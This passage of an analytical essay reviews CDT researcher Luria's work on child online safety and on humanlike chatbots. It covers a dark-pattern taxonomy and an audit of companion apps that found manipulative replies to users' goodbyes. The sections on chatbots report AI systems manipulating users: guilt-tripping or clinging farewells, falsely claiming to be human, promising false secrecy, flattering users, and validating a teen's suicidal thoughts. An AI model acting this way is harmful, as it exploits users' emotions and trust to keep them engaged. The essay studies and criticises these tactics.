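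Other evidence is more favorable to face scans. The symposium report mentions surveys in which parents and children slightly preferred either biometric age estimation or confirmation by a parent. AVPA says that more than 80% of Meta's users choose face estimation when the alternative is a document. Perhaps people dislike face scans but dislike handing over a passport more. The 45 interviews can explain such reactions but cannot show which method most families would accept.

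Symposium participants had warned that requiring parental approval, which the families preferred, could endanger children who depend on the internet for information their parents would withhold, for example about LGBTQ+ identity. Researchers normally need a parent's consent to interview a minor, so such teenagers were probably underrepresented among the families.

The full report, *What Kids and Parents Want* (Luria and Bhatia, 2025), came out in November 2025 and added results on screen time, algorithmic feeds and parents' access to accounts. Participants generally disliked strict time limits such as Virginia's, which was due to restrict minors to one hour of social media a day unless a parent changed the limit. They preferred reminders to take a break. According to CADE's *Center for Democracy & Technology study reveals gaps in child-safety policies*, participants supported parental oversight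 of major decisions, such as downloading a new social media app, but did not want parents to delete a teenager's posts without consent.

Teens generally trusted algorithmic feeds and felt able to correct them by marking posts as uninteresting. New York had passed a law against such feeds for minors because legislators thought they encouraged excessive use. The teens' satisfaction doesn't refute that concern, since people often enjoy things they use too much, and parents in the study did worry about endless scrolling. Luria told Route Fifty that families' perceptions determine whether they adopt a safety measure, and that unpopular rules may drive children to less safe apps. That is plausible, but the study recorded opinions about imagined situations and did not follow what families did.

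In March 2026, Bhatia and Luria used the research to criticise bills before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. They objected to a bill that would make app stores verify ages and preferred the Parents Over Platforms Act, which they said would collect less data and leave more to families. The interviews support those general aims but are weak evidence for choosing one bill over another, because participants judged individual measures rather than whole bills.

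Supporters of the legislation also cited parents' views. The Office of Rep. Guthrie's *Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Initiative* (2026) said that parents overwhelmingly want companies and policymakers to do more. Both sides could be right, since a parent may want Congress to act and still refuse to upload a child's photograph.

### Research inside an advocacy group

CDT had taken a position on age verification before it published the families' views. It announced the August results in its 2025 newsletter *The Landscape for Age Verification*, alongside legal briefs against a Mississippi law and an age-verification requirement in California. A reader could reasonably suspect that CDT would be less willing to publish interviews with families who favoured face scans.

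The reports contain some safeguards against this. *This is Transparency to Me* and *Screened Out* describe their procedures in detail, including the card topics and the tests, so critics can see what participants responded to. An outside ethics board approved the transparency study, though such boards mainly protect participants and do not look for political bias. The Knight Foundation funded that study and the symposium, as both reports disclose. The acknowledgements in *Screened Out* thank outside readers but name no funder. Two of those readers, Olga Akselrod and Cody Venzke, had already written for the American Civil Liberties Union about how AI might keep people from being hired, so they were unlikely to challenge the report's basic outlook.

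Peer review is a more independent check, and the studies of algorithms and hiring tests both led to papers at academic conferences. Luria and Bhatia posted the family study on SocArXiv, where researchers can share papers before journal review. Reviewers can find errors in a method or an overstated conclusion, but they usually cannot see the full interviews, so they cannot tell which quotations the researchers left out.

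They also have little influence over which questions an organisation chooses to study. In November 2025, CDT's research team held a panel that CDT (2025) described as a discussion of how to research the harms of digital technologies. Researchers who set out to study harms will probably find more of them than researchers who ask about harms and benefits together. The choice of method may also matter, because interviews with a deliberately varied group bring out differences between people, which makes flexible rules look better than uniform ones. CDT itself tends to favour flexible rules on child safety, so its researchers have less reason to notice this effect.

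Some findings were awkward for CDT, which suggests that the researchers did not simply confirm its positions. Participants in the transparency study felt fairly positive about recommendation algorithms. They also cared little about posts that platforms hid from them, although a CDT colleague had published research on that practice the same year. *Screened Out* includes the views of participants who liked taking tests at home or thought the tests might reduce bias in some cases.

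Luria also addressed the relationship between research and policy in a 2025 paper, *Beyond "Policy-Washing"*, whose subtitle calls for "genuine policy engagement" in human-centred computing. "Policy-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, presumably refers to research that is presented as relevant to policy but does little to inform it. Genuine engagement would then require researchers to study questions that policymakers face and involve them in the work, instead of adding a paragraph of advice at the end of a paper.

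Luria's work at CDT meets much of that standard. Agency representatives took part in the symposium, the family study tested measures from real bills, and Bhatia and Luria published their criticism on the day the House committee was due to consider the legislation. CDT's newsletters and the press coverage of these studies mention no lawmaker or agency that used the findings, so it is unclear whether the work changed any decisions.

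## The case against humanlike chatbots

Luria (2025) argued in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, a Tech Policy Press article, that companies should stop making chatbots imitate people. That week, news organisations had reported a lawsuit by the parents of a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT. Reuters had also described the death of a cognitively impaired man who fell on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had claimed to be a real woman.

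Luria criticizes anthropomorphic design, which gives a system humanlike traits. A chatbot may appear to type or pause for thought, use phrases such as "I remember", or exclaim "Ouch!" In more extreme cases, a Meta chatbot in a Facebook group claimed to have a gifted and disabled child, and chatbots on the companion app Replika regularly produce declarations of love.

People respond to such cues socially, whether or not they mean to. Some become attached to a chatbot and are distressed when an update changes its apparent personality. Luria thinks even a weaker attachment can make people trust a chatbot's answers too much. She also worries that people who get used to a companion that always agrees with them may become worse at dealing with other people. She thinks neurodiverse people are especially vulnerable, as are teenagers with little experience of relationships.

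Luria proposes making chatbots non-anthropomorphic, at least by default. A companion chatbot could offer emotional support without claiming "I also feel that way sometimes." It would still use ordinary language but would not insert a "hmm" or tell users how much it enjoys talking to them.

Making chatbots less humanlike would help more in some of the article's cases than in others. The chatbot that a man set out to meet had falsely claimed to be human, and Luria wants to remove such claims. According to Joshi and colleagues, Adam Raine's parents allege in the lawsuit that the chatbot presented the teenager's suicidal thoughts as legitimate. A chatbot with no personality could produce text just as dangerous. Constant agreement is also a separate problem, since an impersonal program can still tell users they are right.

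Luria also points to robot design, where researchers have deliberately built machines that do not resemble people, an approach she calls "proven" to reflect a system's abilities more accurately. Her early work offers little support for that claim, because the device-like Vyo still bowed and seemed to breathe, and the 2017 experiment did not compare it with a humanlike robot.

In her public statements about AI risk, Luria discusses how the design of products already on the market can harm users through emotional dependence, misplaced trust, and loss of privacy or money. She does not discuss catastrophic risk in the article, the later report on dark patterns, or her interviews about that report.

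### Thirty-seven dark patterns

Luria ended the article by calling humanlike chatbots a dark pattern in disguise. A dark pattern is a deceptive or manipulative design choice that may undermine a user's autonomy or wellbeing, such as a cookie notice that takes one click to accept and several to decline. Two weeks later, the Center for Democracy & Technology's commentary *AI-Powered Deception* (2025) suggested that dark patterns in chatbots were subtler and more embedded than older ones. It based this on "a brief look" and said researchers had yet to identify the chatbot patterns fully.

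Joshi and colleagues published the fuller study, *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, in May 2026. They started with patterns that researchers had already described in websites, games, social media and other technologies. They kept those relevant to chatbots and worked out how each might appear in a conversation. They then looked for examples in current products and grouped the patterns into themes.

The researchers say they started with hundreds of existing taxonomies, but the Center for Democracy & Technology wrote in a summary that they started with hundreds of patterns, which seems more likely. The researchers do not report how many they discarded or whether several people made the selection independently, so another team might have produced a different list.

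Counting paired entries separately, the 37 patterns fall into five categories:

| Category | Patterns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | 9 | Meta AI promised a user that it "won't tell a soul" their secret, although company staff may read chats |
| Informationally misleading design | 8 | ChatGPT's reminder to take a break had a large black button for "keep chatting" and only small, vague text for leaving |
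| User autonomy compromised for engagement | 4 | Replika rewarded users for logging in every day |
| False social and emotional connection | 7 | A companion chatbot claimed to have watched a film and discussed what it liked |
| Incentivized and coercive monetization | 9 | Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that turned out to require a paid upgrade |

Some of the patterns are hypothetical. Joshi and colleagues had no evidence that chatbot companies aim advertisements at users in vulnerable moments. They also had not seen a company demand payment to preserve a chatbot's memories of a user, though they thought users attached to the chatbot would find such a demand hard to refuse.

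Joshi and colleagues would rule out some patterns entirely, including guilt-tripping and hidden purchases, but they do not consider every pattern harmful in itself. Some users enjoy role-play or daily rewards, though these become more worrying if a company uses the resulting attachment to sell upgrades.

They recommend that developers collect only necessary data, make accounts easy to delete and show people how much time they spend chatting. Developers should let conversations end naturally, without guilt or simulated distress. They should also label paid content, explain what each subscription includes and avoid mentioning a user's bond with the chatbot when selling an upgrade.

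Joshi and colleagues give more cautious advice on humanlike design than Luria's article does. They propose an option that removes the social and emotional layers, "possibly set as the default". They recommend in the executive summary that simulated emotion be opt-in, but in the detailed recommendations they ask only for an easy way to opt out. The difference matters because, as they point out, people tend to keep default settings.

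### How common the patterns are

Luria told 404 Media that dark patterns "aren't just common" but shape people's interactions with "all the major AI chatbot interfaces", mostly in small ways that add up. The taxonomy cannot show this for most of the patterns. Its examples come from news reports, other published material and the researchers' own prompts, and the researchers call them indicative because a chatbot may respond differently next time. Meta AI's promise of secrecy, for example, shows that such a reply is possible, but not how often users get one.

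The claim has better support for settings than for conversations. ChatGPT saves chats by default, which affects every user who doesn't change the setting, and one observation is enough to confirm this.

The claim also depends on a broad definition of dark patterns. When the researchers asked about furniture, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the room's dimensions and the budget. Joshi and colleagues classed this as "Privacy Zuckering", which means getting people to share more than they intended, though they acknowledged that such questions can be helpful. They classed ChatGPT's offer to interpret a medical report as "Safety Blackmail", even though it advised the user to leave out their name and ID number. With a definition this broad, dark patterns are bound to be common, but many of them may be harmless.

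*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides better evidence on frequency. It examines how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each of six apps, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

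PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellbeing, gave none.

These figures depend on a judgement about which replies are manipulative. About a third of the replies counted as manipulative suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say without manipulating anyone. De Freitas and colleagues also call the goodbyes "real", although they chose the messages at random from a prepared list. They did not test general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so the audit cannot support Luria's claim about all the major products.

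Joshi and colleagues also misreport one of the audit's results. They write that 21% of the replies implied that the user was neglecting the chatbot, but it was 21% of the manipulative replies, or about 8% of all replies from the five apps.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to an AI companion named Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

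| Type of reply | What Jessie's reply conveyed | Further messages (mean) | Further seconds (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Goodbye, and have a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 |
| Emotional neglect | It exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 |
| Premature exit | They were just getting to know each other | 0.98 | 43 |
| Pressure to respond | The user is leaving without answering | 1.46 | 55 |
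| Restraint | It grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 |
| Fear of missing out | It has one more thing to say first | 3.60 | 98 |

The researchers reported that chatbots' manipulative replies to users' goodbyes increased engagement by up to 14 times, though the most effective reply added about three messages and 80 seconds. Participants stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while anger led people to answer the pushier ones.

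The neutral reply matters to Luria's argument because it was humanlike too. Jessie "hoped" the participant would have a peaceful day, yet at least three-quarters of participants left without writing again. The most effective reply withheld information, which an impersonal program can also do. ChatGPT has ended answers with teasers about what it could reveal next. In a follow-up experiment, withholding information worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it does not seem to require much of a bond. Making chatbots less humanlike would therefore not necessarily stop them from using this tactic. However, these experiments measured behaviour over minutes and cannot test Luria's concern about attachments that develop over months.

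### Telling users they are talking to a machine

Lawmakers in nearly every US state introduced chatbot safety bills between 2024 and 2026, according to Karpas (2026) in the Tech Policy Press podcast *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*. Most of the bills focused on transparency or disclosure, such as regular reminders that the user is talking to a chatbot.

Luria had argued in 2025 that telling people a chatbot is not human misses the problem, because most already know. She repeated the point in the August 2026 podcast, citing ongoing research that had found very few users who did not. She told Karpas that knowing "doesn't change how our brain works in response." Karpas compared chatbots to the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Adults and children became attached to it even though they knew it was not alive.

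The experiment with Jessie provides stronger evidence for Luria's view. De Freitas and colleagues told participants they would be talking to an AI. Yet 43% of the 250 conversations they examined that continued after a manipulative goodbye contained polite responses. Even after Jessie pretended to grab them by the arm, some participants stayed polite, and one suggested talking again later that evening.

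But people can know that a chatbot is a machine without noticing its attempts to keep them in the conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a 2026 talk about the research, De Freitas reported that curiosity was less likely to make people stay if they perceived an intention to manipulate them. A warning about the tactic might therefore work better than a reminder that the chatbot is an AI.

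Disclosure can also protect the few people who mistake a chatbot for a human, such as the man who went to meet Meta's chatbot. In November 2026, the legal scholar Andelka Phillips asked Character.ai chatbots whether they were human, and two said yes, according to Phillips in *The Ticker Tape*. One was playing Oscar Wilde and the other a time traveller, so most users would recognise the fiction, but a confused person might not.

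A rule against such answers would do very little harm to other users. Luria's objection is a weak argument against requiring disclosure, though it is a good reason not to rely on disclosure alone. She accepts that transparency can be important, and the 2026 report recommends telling users clearly when role-play or simulated emotion is fictional.

### What users might lose

Humanlike chatbots also help some people. Earlier research by De Freitas and others found that AI companions can reduce loneliness because users feel heard. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this research but also cite a study in which extensive use increased loneliness and dependence. Both results could be correct, since a person may benefit from an occasional conversation with a chatbot but be worse off talking to one all evening.

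The Bennett School at Cambridge (2025) described a similar conflict in mental health care. More than 16,000 people had been waiting over 18 months for mental health treatment, and the UK Council for Psychotherapy wants governments to invest in public AI companions. But the constant availability and imitation of emotion that make companions comforting may also make people dependent on them.

If people benefit because they feel heard, a chatbot that seems less like a listener may help them less. Luria replies that companies can reduce humanlike traits "without necessarily compromising function and benefit", but she supports this with an example rather than a trial. Researchers could test her claim by giving lonely people versions of the same companion chatbot that do or don't claim to have feelings, then tracking their loneliness and dependence for several months.

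Some users value these traits. Many people were using GPT-4o as a companion when OpenAI retired it in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*. One user described the loss as the slow death of a two-year bond. This supports Luria's warning about distress, but it also shows how much the chatbot meant to that user. Jess Miers, a law teacher who used to work in policy at Google, told Semafor that AI companies would be easy to blame for tragedies until society dealt with the broader problems behind them.

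Luria's proposal concerns the default, so an adult who wanted a companion with a personality could still turn one on. But lonely people may be the most likely to do so, and the default would then do the least for the people Luria most wants to protect.

Others favour narrower measures. In *Protecting Youth Autonomy from Relational AI*, Zarkos (2026) recommends focusing on features that foster dependency or reduce young people's agency, without treating every emotionally meaningful exchange as harmful. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) also supports targeted safeguards, along with transparency and parental controls, and warns that nearly 100 state bills could create a confusing patchwork of rules.

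The goodbye experiment supports this narrower approach, at least for preventing companies from prolonging conversations. It is less clear whether the approach is enough to prevent unhealthy attachment. In *AI Companions*, Linthicum (2026) introduced a Stanford report on the evidence by noting that the technology was moving faster than the research. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026) are among the other researchers now studying the problem, and they call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns".

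### Design choices and unplanned output

"Dark pattern" is an awkward term for some of the behaviour in the taxonomy. Somebody decides where to put a button on an ordinary website, but a chatbot's replies come from a language model that predicts likely text, and nobody at the company may have planned a particular sentence. Luria told Karpas that dark patterns nudge users in a direction that "prioritizes company interest". The 37 patterns include hallucinations, or confident false statements, and it is hard to see how a company usually benefits from those.

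Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many harmful outputs are unintentional, and they use the term for anything that has a manipulative effect on users, whatever the company intended. They argue that design still matters, because developers choose the training data and instructions and can tune a model to be friendlier or to keep people talking. They also note that the patterns differ between platforms.

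The audit of goodbyes supports this, since the share of manipulative replies ranged from 59% on PolyBuzz to none on Flourish. It does not show which design choices caused the difference. Flourish had a different purpose from the other apps and did not sell premium add-ons. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly selected popular characters, and Character.ai's users create its characters. A clingy goodbye may therefore come from a user's description of a character, though the company still chooses to offer that character.

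US consumer protection law focuses on unfair and deceptive commercial practices, which may not cover gradual psychological harm. OpenAI can easily redesign ChatGPT's break reminder, and a regulator can check the result by looking at it. Preventing a model from ever claiming to miss someone is harder, because training does not always remove unwanted behaviour.

Regulators could set a maximum rate for this kind of behaviour instead of demanding perfection. They could repeat the goodbye test on each new version of an app and require the company to reduce the number of manipulative replies. Joshi and colleagues recommend a similar approach to flattery and emotional reinforcement, with independent tests and public results.
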